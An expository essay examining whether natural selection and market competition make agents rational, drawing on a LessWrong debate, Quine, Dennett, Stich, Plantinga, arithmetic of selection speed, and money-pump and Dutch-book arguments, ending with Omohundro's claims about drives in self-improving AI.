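# Does selection make agents rational? The argument from natural selection and competition, and where it fails

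## What the argument says and the ideas it needs

The argument from selection is that agents that ignore good reasoning lose to agents that follow it, so any agent that can last must be rational. Selection here means that a population changes because some heritable or copied traits spread faster than others. The population can consist of animals, firms, investors or customs. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett appealed to evolution to explain why human beliefs are mostly true. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman appealed to competition to explain why firms behave roughly as if they maximised profit.

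A dispute on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, shows most clearly what people want from the selection argument. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to show that no argument, however good, convinces every possible mind. He was arguing against the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would work out the right morality unaided, but his reasoning applies to every subject. A mind is a physical system. If one system accepts an argument, an engineer could in principle build a near copy that rejects it, say by adding a part that flips the final signal. So whether an argument is convincing depends on the mind that receives it. What a mind learns from experience also depends on the mind. Suppose two minds watch four red balls and one white ball come out of a barrel, and both follow Bayes's rule, the probability rule for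 updating beliefs on evidence. One can put the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7 and the other at 2/7, because they started from different assumptions about the barrel.

Some readers took mathematics and science to be exempt from this. Chris Hallquist replied in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) by describing possible minds that such arguments would not persuade. One rejects modus ponens, the rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Adding a further premise ("if you accept those two, you must accept B") doesn't help, since the mind can accept that premise too and still not draw the conclusion. Another expects the past not to repeat, and when its predictions fail, it defends this habit on the ground that the habit has never worked before. A third never learns. It is certain that a monkey filled an urn by tossing in each ball independently, red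 with probability 1/4, so after any run of draws, even three reds in a row, it still puts the chance that the next ball is red at 1/4.

Hallquist granted that such minds are unlikely to evolve and probably would not survive long. But he thought it easy to imagine a mind that gets along well in the world and that no evidence could sway on particular questions, such as someone who could never be talked out of believing that the earth is young.

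Several commenters thought he had conceded more than he realised. One of them, dspeyer, described a mind that does not want to die, knows that a certain drink is poison, and concludes that it should therefore drink it. Such a mind would soon die. dspeyer suggested that if we count only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, some arguments are universally compelling after all, at least in mathematics. Another commenter would have first required that a mind be able to function among similar minds. Phil Goetz had gone further in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, suggesting that sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary less than humans do once minds have to compete for resources.

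Appealing to survival seems to avoid circular reasoning. Anyone who claims that every sane mind accepts modus ponens needs a definition of sanity that doesn't already include accepting it, and a commenter on Hallquist's post made this objection. Survival looks like an independent test because we can find out who survived without first deciding who reasoned well. If all the survivors turn out to accept modus ponens and learn from experience, that supports those habits in a way that popularity among humans alone could not.

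One commenter in the same thread objected that a mind can do well by refusing to be persuaded, as people do when they ignore unpopular truths and promote whatever makes them liked. When someone asked whether any mind could get by while ignoring modus ponens, the reply was that it could deny the rule only in some situations, or simply deny the premises. Another commenter accepted that long-lasting minds would probably share many conclusions that we call objective, but doubted that they would share our ways of reaching them.

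### The five steps

Nobody in the thread wrote the argument out in full. Written out, it takes five steps.

1. Agents differ in how they reason, and they pass the differences on.
2. Better reasoning gives truer beliefs or better decisions.
3. Truer beliefs or better decisions bring more offspring, wealth or market share.
4. The advantage is large and lasting enough to remove the other agents faster than new ones arrive.
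5. The agents that remain are rational in the sense claimed, on all questions and not only on those that selection tested.

Each step is a separate claim, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. A finding that traders with accurate forecasts earn more supports step 3 but doesn't show whether the inaccurate traders ever disappear. The objections in the thread also apply to different steps. The person who prospers by believing what is popular is a counterexample to step 3, because in that case the truer belief doesn't help. The contented believer in a young earth is a counterexample to step 5, because selection may have acted on that person's reasoning about food, money and neighbours without ever acting on their reasoning about geology. The poison drinker example is persuasive mainly because the mistake, unlike most errors of reasoning, is fatal at once, which makes the advantage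 in step 4 as large as it can be.

None of the steps is specific to genes. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues discuss genetic evolution alongside two other processes that work on whole populations, market selection and cultural evolution. In genetic evolution, parents pass traits to offspring. In a market, a trader whose decisions earn more ends up with more capital, and so more influence on prices, and she keeps the same method from one period to the next. In cultural evolution, people copy the practices of those who are successful or respected. This report uses "fitness" for success in all three cases, meaning the rate at which a type multiplies, in offspring or, in markets, in wealth.

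According to Bhui and colleagues, natural selection needs variation between individuals, a correlation between the traits of parents and offspring, and traits that differ in their effects on survival or reproduction. Each of these conditions can fail. Without variation there is nothing to select. Heredity weakens when one gene affects several traits or when genes mask each other's effects. A changing environment can make a useful trait harmful. Step 1 fails if variation is missing or heredity is weak, and the effect in step 4 may not be "lasting" if the environment is unstable. Cultural evolution can also fail, because strict enforcement of norms can suppress the variation it works on. In markets, a trader who has correctly spotted a wrong price may run out of capital if the error grows before it is corrected.

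Cultural evolution also makes it hard to tell what selection has favored. People can acquire an excellent hunting technique by copying a respected hunter, and the result may look as though someone had weighed the costs and benefits when, as Bhui and colleagues note, no individual did. The technique can spread without any habit of good reasoning spreading with it, and copiers who move to new terrain may be unable to adapt it. An argument that infers people's rationality from the success of their practices has to rule out this possibility.

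What counts as "better reasoning" in step 2 depends on the environment. The "no free lunch" theorems about learning and search show that no algorithm is best in every possible environment, and that any assumption a learner relies on will mislead it in some of them. One commenter under Hallquist's post observed that minds which expect the past not to repeat would do well in a world where it does not, though the commenter doubted that such a world makes sense in the long run. The argument can be limited to agents in worlds with stable regularities, including ours. But selection still fits reasoning to the environments in which it took place, and step 5 extends the result to questions from outside them.

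### What "rational" can mean

Philosophers commonly distinguish two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs in ways that fit the evidence and the rules of logic and probability. Instrumental rationality is choosing the acts that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. The two usually go together, because badly mistaken beliefs make it hard to achieve one's goals. But a man who sincerely overrates himself may win others over more easily than one who has to lie about his abilities, and Bhui and colleagues mention this kind of self-deception among the reasons why natural selection need not favour accurate perception. The argument therefore has two versions. The version about belief requires selection to reward true beliefs, while the version about decision requires it only to reward good choices, however the agent arrives at them.

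Instrumental rationality is about how well an agent pursues whatever goals it has, while fitness also depends on what those goals are. A couple who want no children and use contraception reliably serve their goal well, but their genetic fitness is zero. A commenter under Hallquist's post similarly pointed out that a requirement that minds survive rules out minds that want to die, however well they reason about it. Some writers accept this and apply selection to goals directly. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that pure reason cannot compel a mind that starts from no assumptions, but argues that among agents that persist, improve themselves and compete, goals that involve gaining intelligence and keeping options open have a systematic advantage. This is a claim about what the survivors will want, and an agent with a losing goal might still reason flawlessly.

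The biologist Alex Kacelnik complained in 2006 that whether animals are rational has no definite answer, because different fields define "rational" differently. PP-rationality, his name for the sense common to philosophy and psychology, concerns process and requires an agent to hold its beliefs for appropriate reasons. E-rationality, the economist's sense, requires an agent's choices to be consistent with one another, however the agent arrived at them. B-rationality, the biologist's sense, requires behaviour to maximise fitness.

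The conclusion depends on which of these senses step 5 uses. In the biologist's sense, the conclusion is uninteresting and nearly true by definition, since a type that displaces all the others must have been fitter than they were over that period. One commenter proposed to count as sufficiently sane anything effective enough to threaten his values, including the flu virus, and another replied, in effect, that the virus can't learn mathematics. People who hoped to restore universally compelling arguments wanted the philosopher's sense, in which the survivors draw conclusions for good reasons. That version is the hardest to reach, because selection acts on what agents do, and different ways of thinking can lead to the same act.

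The economist's sense lies somewhere between, and it is the one suited to mathematics. Its core is a set of consistency axioms, rules that choices must obey if we are to describe them as maximising one fixed scale of value. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. We could not describe an agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A as a maximiser, because the options would need scores with $a > b > c > a$, and no numbers satisfy that. Another is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option does not change the preference between the first two. A diner violates it by ordering chicken rather than fish, then switching to fish on hearing that there is also beef. If the scores for chicken and fish were fixed, learning about the beef could not reverse their order.

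These axioms constrain the pattern of choices but not what the scale measures. Someone who always prefers less food to more can satisfy them all while starving, so consistency does not guarantee fitness. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a commentary on work by Kacelnik, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorena Pompilio, reports this and also that fitness does not require consistency. Some animals occasionally take an option that yields less energy than the best one available, which lets them check whether the environment has changed. This behaviour is adaptive, even though it makes their recorded choices look intransitive. One could reply that the animal has a consistent preference for food plus information, and that the observer has described its options too narrowly. That may be right, but if a defender can redescribe the options after every violation, the axioms become impossible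 to break, and it is no longer a discovery that the survivors obey them.

Consistency among beliefs does not guarantee truth either. Bhui and colleagues distinguish coherence, which is agreement with the rules of logic and probability, from correspondence, which is agreement with the facts. The mind that never learns about the urn is fully coherent because it applies the rules of probability correctly to a fixed assumption. If that assumption is false, the mind stays wrong forever.

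Still, selection does lead to consistency in some models. Bhui and colleagues cite evolutionary models that yield the classic economic axioms for choice under uncertainty, and others that yield Bayes's rule. Whether such results apply to actual animals and people depends on the models' assumptions.

### How fast selection works

Step 4 is about quantities, and simple arithmetic gives a feel for it. Take a population with two types, in which the better reasoners multiply 1% faster per generation than the others. Suppose they start as 1% of the population. The ratio of better to worse is then 1 to 99. For the better type to make up 99%, the ratio has to become 99 to 1, which is a growth of 99 × 99 = 9,801 times. Each generation multiplies the ratio by 1.01, so the number of generations $n$ satisfies

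$$1.01^n = 9{,}801, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 9{,}801}{\ln 1.01} \approx 924.$$

With an advantage of 10%, the same calculation gives about 97 generations. For small advantages, the number of generations is roughly 9.2 divided by the advantage, so halving the advantage doubles that number.

At 25 years to a human generation, 924 generations is about 23,000 years. That is not absurd for a genetic change, since Bhui and colleagues put selection on the gene for digesting milk in adulthood at between 2,000 and 20,000 years. But the same rate of change is far too slow for a market. If accurate investors' wealth grows 1% faster per year than inaccurate investors' wealth, their share of the total takes 924 years to rise from 1% to 99%, and the first modern stock exchange, in Amsterdam, opened only a little over 420 years ago. Even with a 10% yearly advantage, which would be enormous, it would take 97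 years.

All this assumes the advantage never reverses. If a way of reasoning gains 1% per generation for 500 generations, then conditions change and it loses 1% per generation for the next 500, the ratio ends within about 5% of where it started.

The calculation also leaves out copying errors. Suppose that one in a thousand of the better type's offspring (or pupils, or successors in the firm) reasons in the worse way. If the better type has a 1% advantage, the worse type settles at about 10% of the population, where selection removes it as fast as faulty copying replaces it. With a 10% advantage, it settles at about 1%. If one in a hundred comes out wrong instead, a 1% advantage no longer makes up for the losses, since 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly below 1. The better type then slowly dies out, even though it is better in every generation. Reasoning habits that are hard to teach are vulnerable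 to this kind of loss.

Chance matters most when a trait is new. In the standard model of a large population, if one individual carries a new trait that gives a 1% advantage, its line has only about a 2% chance of lasting. Otherwise the line dies out by chance within its first generations, before the advantage can make much difference.

### Growth over many periods

So far each type has grown at a steady rate. When growth fluctuates, the ordinary average is a poor guide to which types last. A stock of anything (seeds, money, members of a lineage) might alternate between doubling in one period and falling to 0.4 of its size in the next. The average of the two factors is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, which would mean growth of 20% a period. But over two periods the stock multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Per period that is $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894$, so the stock shrinks by about 11% a period, and after twenty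 periods it is down to roughly a tenth of its original size. The factor 0.894 is the stock's geometric mean growth, the constant factor per period that would produce the same overall change, and it determines long-run size. It is lower than the ordinary average because each loss reduces the base on which later gains build.

A cautious agent can therefore outgrow one with a higher average return. Suppose a second agent puts half of its stock into the same venture each period and leaves the other half idle. Its stock multiplies by 1.5 in good periods and by 0.7 in bad ones. The ordinary average is 1.1, but a good period and a bad one together multiply the stock by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. The stock therefore grows by about 2.5% a period, and in time the cautious agent owns nearly all the stock there is.

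The bold agent may have made no mistake by the economist's standard. An agent that always maximises its average wealth next period satisfies the consistency axioms, and its beliefs about the odds may also be accurate. It disappears because maximising next period's average wealth does not maximise long-run growth.

Which average applies to a population depends on whether chance affects its members separately or all together. Suppose each member of a large type faces a separate coin toss. In every period about half of them double and half fall to 0.4, so the type as a whole grows by about 20%. If instead one toss decides the outcome for all of them, as when a drought or a crash hits everyone at once, the type shrinks by about 11% a period in the long run. An investor who puts everything back into one venture is always in the second position, because each loss applies to all her wealth.

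## Philosophers' arguments that evolution favours true belief

Two minds can watch the same balls come out of a barrel and expect different things next because they began with different assumptions about it. Humans also begin with assumptions, and most of ours seem to serve us well. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, approached this good fortune through a puzzle invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after 2100 will be blue, and everybody expects them to be green.

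Induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, needs some prior sense of which things belong together. Quine held that this sense is innate in humans. But an innate sense of similarity could fit the world badly, and then our expectations would keep failing. Quine found "some encouragement in Darwin", because creatures whose inductions habitually fail have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die without leaving offspring. Boucher (2020), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*, treats this answer as the classic statement of the case from evolution.

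Boucher's restatement is stronger than the original, which mentions only "encouragement" and the extreme case of a creature that is habitually wrong, and it is easier to attack. On this version, our species would not have succeeded in evolution unless our everyday beliefs were mostly true and our inferences mostly reliable. It has succeeded, so they are. In a 1981 essay, the philosopher Jerry Fodor made an equally strong claim, that natural selection leaves no organism alive that doesn't know the elements of logic.

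In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) used evolution to explain why we are so good at predicting what people do. We treat a person as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe given her situation and what she ought to want given her needs, and predict that she will act on those beliefs to get what she wants. Dennett called this the intentional strategy. It works on people nearly all the time, and also on birds, fish and chess programs. For example, we expect a chess program not to take our knight if it would then lose a rook. Dennett's explanation for why the strategy works on people was that evolution has made us rational, so that by and large we have the beliefs and desires we ought to have. He thought this answer was true but uninformative, because it doesn't explain how the brain makes us rational.

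Dennett also concluded that believers mostly believe truths. His rule was to credit an agent with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has put within reach. He thought false beliefs need a special explanation, which itself consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett also gave the example of Democritus, who knew which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals, even if his physics was entirely wrong. Dennett guessed that less than a tenth of anyone's beliefs would fall outside the rule, though he doubted that beliefs could be counted.

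That is a good argument that everyday beliefs, such as those about sandals, are mostly true, but it doesn't show that beliefs about physics are. Democritus could hold millions of ordinary true beliefs and still be wrong about every question he studied as a philosopher.

Dennett also had an argument that didn't depend on evolution. He held that ascribing beliefs to something means assuming that it is rational, so we cannot coherently describe a believer who reasons badly. The philosopher Stephen Stich disagreed in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a paper from the early 1980s that he later reprinted (Stich, 2011). When a boy at a lemonade stand gives us the wrong change, we conclude that he is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. If that is right, we can coherently describe bad reasoning, and how much of it there is becomes a question of fact. The case for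 human rationality then has to rest on evolution alone.

### Stich's reconstruction

Dennett said that we could use the intentional strategy even on creatures from another planet, provided that natural selection had operated there. He only hinted at why selection would be enough. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, turned the hints into a two-premise argument.

- Natural selection favours ways of reasoning that generally yield true beliefs, because an organism with a higher ratio of true beliefs to false ones copes better with its environment than its rivals do.
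- A way of reasoning that generally yields true beliefs is a rational one.
- So natural selection favours rational ways of reasoning.

Anyone who accepts this argument has to explain away a good deal of psychological evidence that people reason badly. For example, Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half masked, and asked which masks they would have to remove to learn whether every card with a circle on the left also had a circle on the right. The correct choices are the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right, because only those two could break the rule. Five of 128 university students answered correctly. If millions of years of selection have made us rational, then the experiment or the psychologists' interpretation of it must be flawed, but Stich thought the flaw was in the evolutionary argument.

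The premise about true beliefs combines step 3, that true beliefs lead to more offspring, with step 4, that selection has had enough time to act on this advantage. The premise about rationality belongs to step 5. Step 1 is assumed but not stated, and Stich came to doubt it too. Boucher reports that by 1990 Stich found it implausible that our ways of reasoning come mainly from biological evolution rather than culture. If he was right, the millions of years of genetic change are the wrong period to examine.

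### Garcia's rats

The psychologist John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then enough radiation to make them ill. A single episode gave the rats a strong aversion to the flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or food pellets of a particular size. When they had eaten two substances before falling ill, which one they later avoided depended much more on how new it was to them than on how recently they had eaten it.

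The rats behave as though they had concluded that the flavour causes sickness, and Stich took the rule behind this to be innate and a product of selection. In the laboratory the conclusion is always false, because the radiation made them ill. Stich suspected that it is mostly false in the wild too, since rats, like people, probably catch many illnesses from viruses and bacteria that don't travel in food. He knew of no studies that tested this, but he said that his argument didn't depend on it, and that no student of natural selection would be puzzled if most of these aversions did turn out to be mistaken. Selection can keep a rule that is usually wrong if the rule prevents the most harmful mistakes. Where other food is plentiful, a rat that avoids a harmless food loses little, while one that returns to a poisonous food may die. Models in which some errors do more harm than others make this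 trade-off exact.

One could object that a rat with an aversion need not believe anything. Stich replied that this misses the point, because selection could shape beliefs in the same way as it shapes aversions. It could, but the objection has more force than he allowed. A woman who thinks there is one chance in ten that the mushrooms made her ill will also refuse them next time. She behaves like the rat but has no false belief. So selection for avoiding a food is selection for false belief only in creatures that must believe a food is harmful before they will avoid it. The rats are evidence against the version of the selection argument that concerns belief, but not against the version that concerns decision, because avoiding the food is a good choice.

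An agent with one unreliable rule also need not have many false beliefs. A rat that is wrong about a flavour may be right about where its burrow is, which tunnels lead out of it, and what a cat smells like. Stich was talking about the beliefs that one way of reasoning produces, and Dennett about all of an agent's beliefs, so both could be right. Boucher reads Stich as denying that evolution guarantees reliable minds, without claiming that it produces unreliable ones.

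Stich did make the more radical claim elsewhere that in many environments false beliefs are more useful than true ones. The best candidates are flattering beliefs about oneself. People tend to overrate their own intelligence, attractiveness and prospects, and Boucher notes that those who do so are generally happier and have the confidence that many tasks require. Unlike the rat's rule, which is useful because the flavour sometimes really was the cause, high self-regard could be useful even if it were never accurate.

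Dennett later took such exceptions seriously. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) began from the presumption that true beliefs are adaptive and false ones maladaptive, and asked how to explain the routine exceptions. They separated mistakes caused by a breakdown of the belief-forming system, such as delusions, from those the system makes when it is working normally, for example because its information is incomplete. A breakdown is no evidence about what selection favoured, so only the mistakes of a normally working system count against the premise about true beliefs. A presumption with routine exceptions is much weaker than Dennett's 1981 claim that our evolutionary history "guarantees" that the intentional strategy is a safe bet.

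### Reliable methods outside their home

Stich argued that even if selection favoured ways of reasoning that mostly yield truths, those ways of reasoning would not have to be rational. His first example was a species of toad described by the zoologist John Alcock. The toad learns to avoid a noxious millipede after one bad experience, but it will swallow BBs, small pellets of shot, for as long as someone rolls them past it, and this can leave it unable to leap out of danger. It seems to treat small moving things as food unless they have tasted bad, which was nearly always correct in the places where toads evolved.

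Stich sympathised with readers who have no idea what counts as rational for a toad, and he also gave human examples from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. They argued that people expect causes to resemble their effects, and so assume that great events must have great causes. They cited an anthropologist's reports that the Azande of central Africa treated ringworm with fowl droppings, which look like the infection, and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a monkey whose jerky movements look like convulsions. Nisbett and Ross found the same habit in psychoanalysis and in how their contemporaries explained crime and disease. Stich allowed that resemblance may have been a fair guide to causes for hunter-gatherers, but nobody would defend it as a way of finding out what causes cancer.

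The card task seems to fit this pattern. When the experimenters swapped the circles for envelopes and asked people to test the rule "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (5d meaning five old pence), 22 of 24 people in one experiment chose correctly, though the logic of the two problems is the same. People apparently had a skill with certain kinds of rule, which they could not apply when the content became unfamiliar.

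A defender might answer that no system could keep producing true beliefs for long unless it based them on evidence, and that basing beliefs on evidence is most of what we mean by rationality. This makes reliability and rationality harder to separate than Stich suggests. But the toad also relies on evidence, such as how things look and taste. It cannot notice when that evidence stops being a good guide, and there was no selection pressure for this ability while toads did not encounter rolling shot. Stich was not even sure that getting the right answers in its home setting is enough to make a method rational there, though he thought the philosopher Alvin Goldman would say it is.

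One easy way to save the argument is to define a rational way of reasoning as one that natural selection favours, as Kacelnik's B-rationality does. The conclusion is then true by definition, but, as Stich pointed out, it no longer addresses what the psychologists claimed. They were comparing people's reasoning with logic, probability theory and decision theory, and had never claimed that people reason in ways that did not evolve. The definition would be especially damaging for Dennett, whose intentional strategy was supposed to let us predict an animal's behaviour without studying its physiology, habitat and history in detail. Stich observed that we would need exactly that kind of study to work out what the animal "ought" to believe in this sense.

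Feldman (1988), in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, agreed that the argument from selection fails but thought Stich had not shown why, because Stich's criticisms depended on unsubstantiated interpretations of results from experimental psychology. Stich's rat example is obviously open to this complaint, since he was guessing both why wild rats fall ill and what a rat with an aversion believes.

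Feldman's own objections don't depend on any experiment. He pointed out that even if rational strategies are advantageous, it doesn't follow that we use them. Selection can only spread a trait that has already appeared, and most new traits disappear by chance even when they are useful. Stich's reconstruction doesn't address this gap in steps 1 and 4. Feldman also objected that natural selection need not favour only, or even primarily, reliable strategies, which is close to what Stich had concluded from the rats.

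### Abilities that had no use in the cave

The toad's old rule failed in a new setting, but human beings have often succeeded in applying theirs to atoms and distant stars. This success is puzzling because nobody did theoretical science in the environments where human brains evolved, and it would have done them no good. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that selection could not account for such abilities. As Boucher describes his position, a mind produced by natural selection would be capable only of practical, day-to-day knowledge. Since we also have science, mathematics and philosophy, Wallace concluded that "spirit" must have intervened.

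His conclusion doesn't follow, because an ability that spreads because of one use can have many others. A hunter who reads tracks has to imagine an animal he cannot see, work out what other signs it would have left, and look for them. If he gives up a guess when the signs are missing, he is doing something like testing a hypothesis, and he could use the same procedure on other subjects. Selection might even favour one general method over a collection of special ones, if the general method takes less brain to build and run. Its generality would then be a by-product, and step 5 would have some support, because people could reason well about questions that had played no part in selection.

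That is possible, but the card task is some evidence against it, since people with a fully general grasp of "if" would have managed the circles as easily as the stamps. The success of science is also weak evidence about individual brains. Getting from tracking to astronomy took writing, instruments, long training and criticism from rivals, and for most of human existence people with the same brains produced no real astronomy.

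### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used the gap between fitness and truth to argue against naturalism, the view that human minds come from evolution and not from a creator God. In Boucher's account, Plantinga argued in 1993 that if naturalism is true, evolution shaped our beliefs for fitness and not for truth, so we should be sceptical about them. He held that this scepticism is unjustified because our beliefs are on the whole true, and concluded that naturalism is false. He added that naturalism undermines itself, because someone who accepts it has no reason to trust any belief, including the belief in naturalism.

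Plantinga stated the central claim as a probability. Let $R$ be the statement that our ways of forming beliefs are reliable, $N$ naturalism, and $E$ the statement that our minds evolved. The claim is that

$$P(R \mid N \,\&\, E)$$

is low, or at least that nobody can say what it is. The main ground for this is that selection acts on behaviour, and very different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. A woman who thinks that fire is a spirit that hates to be touched will keep her hand out of it just as surely as a woman who knows that it burns.

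But both women also have to cook, keep warm, and stop the fire from reaching the thatch. A false theory of fire serves them as well as the truth only if it leads to the same actions in everything one can do with fire. Selection across many situations therefore limits error about practical matters, though the woman who believes in the spirit can go on doing so without being worse off. So $P(R \mid N \,\&\, E)$ may be high for beliefs about what fire does and low for beliefs about what fire ultimately is, a difference that is lost if we assign a single probability to all our beliefs.

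Plantinga's inference fails if its premise is only probable. From "if A then B" and "not B" we can conclude "not A", but this pattern is invalid when "probably" is added. If a lottery with a million tickets is fair, ticket 7 will probably lose, but a win for ticket 7 doesn't show that the lottery was probably rigged. We need to compare how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Suppose the probability that our minds are reliable is 0.9 if there is a creator and 0.1 if evolution was unguided. Learning that our minds are reliable then multiplies the odds in favour of a creator by nine. But we also know that 123 out of 128 students failed the card task, and that people overrate themselves. If such errors are nine times as probable under unguided evolution as under a creator who wanted us to reason well, the odds return to their starting value. These probabilities are invented, and the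 lack of good estimates is a difficulty for the argument.

The charge that naturalism undermines itself is harder to dismiss. A naturalist can answer that $N$ and $E$ are only part of what we know. A watch from a careless factory is probably inaccurate, but we can find out that it keeps good time by comparing it with other clocks. Plantinga could reply that we have no such independent check on our faculties, since every check uses them. That seems right, but the same problem faces someone who reasons that a creator must have given us reliable minds, because that reasoning also relies on those faculties. If the doubt is deep enough to disqualify all the naturalist's evidence, it is hard to see how any argument could remove it.

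### Everyday beliefs

Boucher examines the work of Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins, who consider each kind of belief separately. They ask whether the explanation of why people evolved to hold such beliefs depends on the beliefs being true. They think it does for everyday beliefs about trees, cats and other people, because such beliefs help people only if the tree or cat is really there. The leading accounts of how religious belief evolved don't depend on its being true. In some, religion binds groups together, and in others it is a by-product of our readiness to see minds at work behind events. Both kinds of account would work equally well if there were no gods, so Griffiths and Wilkins conclude that evolution gives no support to religious belief. Some philosophers draw the same conclusion about morality, and others dispute it.

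Griffiths and Wilkins also reject the claim that selection produces beliefs that are useful *rather than* true. Hearts promote survival by pumping blood, so it would be a mistake to say that they exist to promote survival rather than to pump blood. In the same way, a belief-forming system may promote survival by finding truths. It will do so imperfectly, just as zebras' long legs are for escaping predators but lions still catch some zebras, because longer legs would have other disadvantages. On this view, an organism tracks relevant truths as accurately as its limited resources and other needs allow. Even Garcia's rats count as tracking the truth with limited resources, because the explanation of their rule is that food sometimes does make rats ill.

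Boucher accepts all this but calls it something of a pyrrhic victory, because a trait can have a function and rarely succeed at it. The function of a sperm cell is to fertilise an egg, and almost none of them do. An animal that flees from every rustle has a system for detecting predators, but most of its alarms are false. To answer the sceptic, Griffiths and Wilkins would have to show that human systems for everyday belief are usually right. They say that these systems are, but according to Boucher their arguments establish only what the systems are for.

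Still, their account suggests where to expect accuracy. Someone who jumps between rocks will fall if she judges the gap too narrow, and waste effort on a detour if she judges it too wide, and she finds out within a second or so. Both mistakes harm her, and she can judge the gap accurately just by looking. Most beliefs about the size, position and movement of nearby things are like this. Beliefs about predators and poisons are different because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, and so are beliefs about one's own merits, because a flattering mistake may bring a reward. Mistaken beliefs about the age of the earth did not affect survival or reproduction, so selection did not act against them.

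Boucher proposes that we stop trying to justify everyday beliefs by appeal to evolution. He follows G. E. Moore, who defended common sense by pointing to things he was certain of, such as the existence of his own body. If we begin by accepting such things, we can use evolution to explain why our minds fit the world as well as they do. This order makes sense because what we know about evolution comes from fossils, breeding records and comparisons of living species, and someone who seriously doubted human observation and inference could not use that evidence to restore confidence in them. We have to reason, and trust the result, before we can say which creatures survived and why, so survival is not an independent test of good reasoning, although it was attractive because it seemed to be one.

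## The argument that inconsistent agents can be exploited

The selection argument about decisions doesn't require agents' beliefs to be true, but it must show that bad decisions put an agent at a disadvantage. The usual answer is that anyone with inconsistent preferences or probabilities will accept a series of deals that together leave her worse off, and that other agents can profit by offering those deals. If that is right, step 3 holds for the consistency axioms, because agents that violate them lose wealth to agents that don't.

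### Money pumps and sure-loss bets

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay 1 unit of money for each improvement. She owns C. A trader offers her B for C and 1 unit, then A for B and 1 unit, and finally C for A and 1 unit. She accepts each offer, so she owns C again but has 3 units less. This is a money pump. Her preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and if she started with 300 units, she has nothing left after 100 rounds. With transitive preferences, she would have stopped paying once she owned her favourite.

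A similar trick works against someone whose probabilities for rain and no rain don't add up to 1. Suppose a woman gives each a probability of 0.6 and will bet at those odds. A bookmaker sells her one ticket that pays 1 unit if it rains and another that pays 1 unit if it doesn't, for 0.6 each. She spends 1.2 and exactly one ticket pays, so she is certain to lose 0.2. If both her probabilities were 0.4, he would buy the two tickets from her for 0.8 and collect 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

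*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives a formal definition, which in standard notation comes to this. The agent gives probabilities $q_j$ to events $H_j$, and an opponent chooses how many tickets $s_j$ she buys on each, with a negative number meaning that she sells. If the world turns out to be $\theta$, her total payoff is

$$\Pi(\theta) = \sum_j s_j\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[\theta \in H_j] - q_j\bigr),$$

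where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A Dutch book exists if the opponent can choose the $s_j$ so that $\Pi(\theta)$ is negative for every $\theta$. Probabilities for an event and its opposite that don't add up to 1 allow this. So does giving different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, or rating rain on Saturday as more likely than rain at some point in the weekend.

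The other half of the argument is the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the rules of probability. But obeying those rules protects an agent only from a guaranteed loss. If the agent bets on draws from an urn and never learns what is in it, a bookmaker who knows can still ruin the agent.

### Omohundro and Yudkowsky on artificial agents

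The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) used these ideas to argue that advanced AI systems would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be there unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He claimed that self-improving systems will come to express their goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. He claimed they will also try to act like the economist's rational agent, which chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

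Omohundro explained the reasoning in a talk from the same year, published as a transcript (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He described someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person drives in circles, wasting time and energy even with no trader involved. Any other agents have an incentive to look for such weaknesses and take money from whoever has them. In evolution, competing species have the same incentive to exploit weaknesses, and Omohundro concluded that both economics and natural selection make agents more rational.

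He also saw that this pressure is limited, because it acts only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He used self-improvement to address this gap in step 5. He argued that an AI that can examine and rewrite itself will consider every way others *could* exploit it, and will remove the weaknesses as long as this doesn't take too many resources. So he did not think that selection alone produces a fully rational agent; the agent must already be able to recognise its own inconsistencies and want to remove them.

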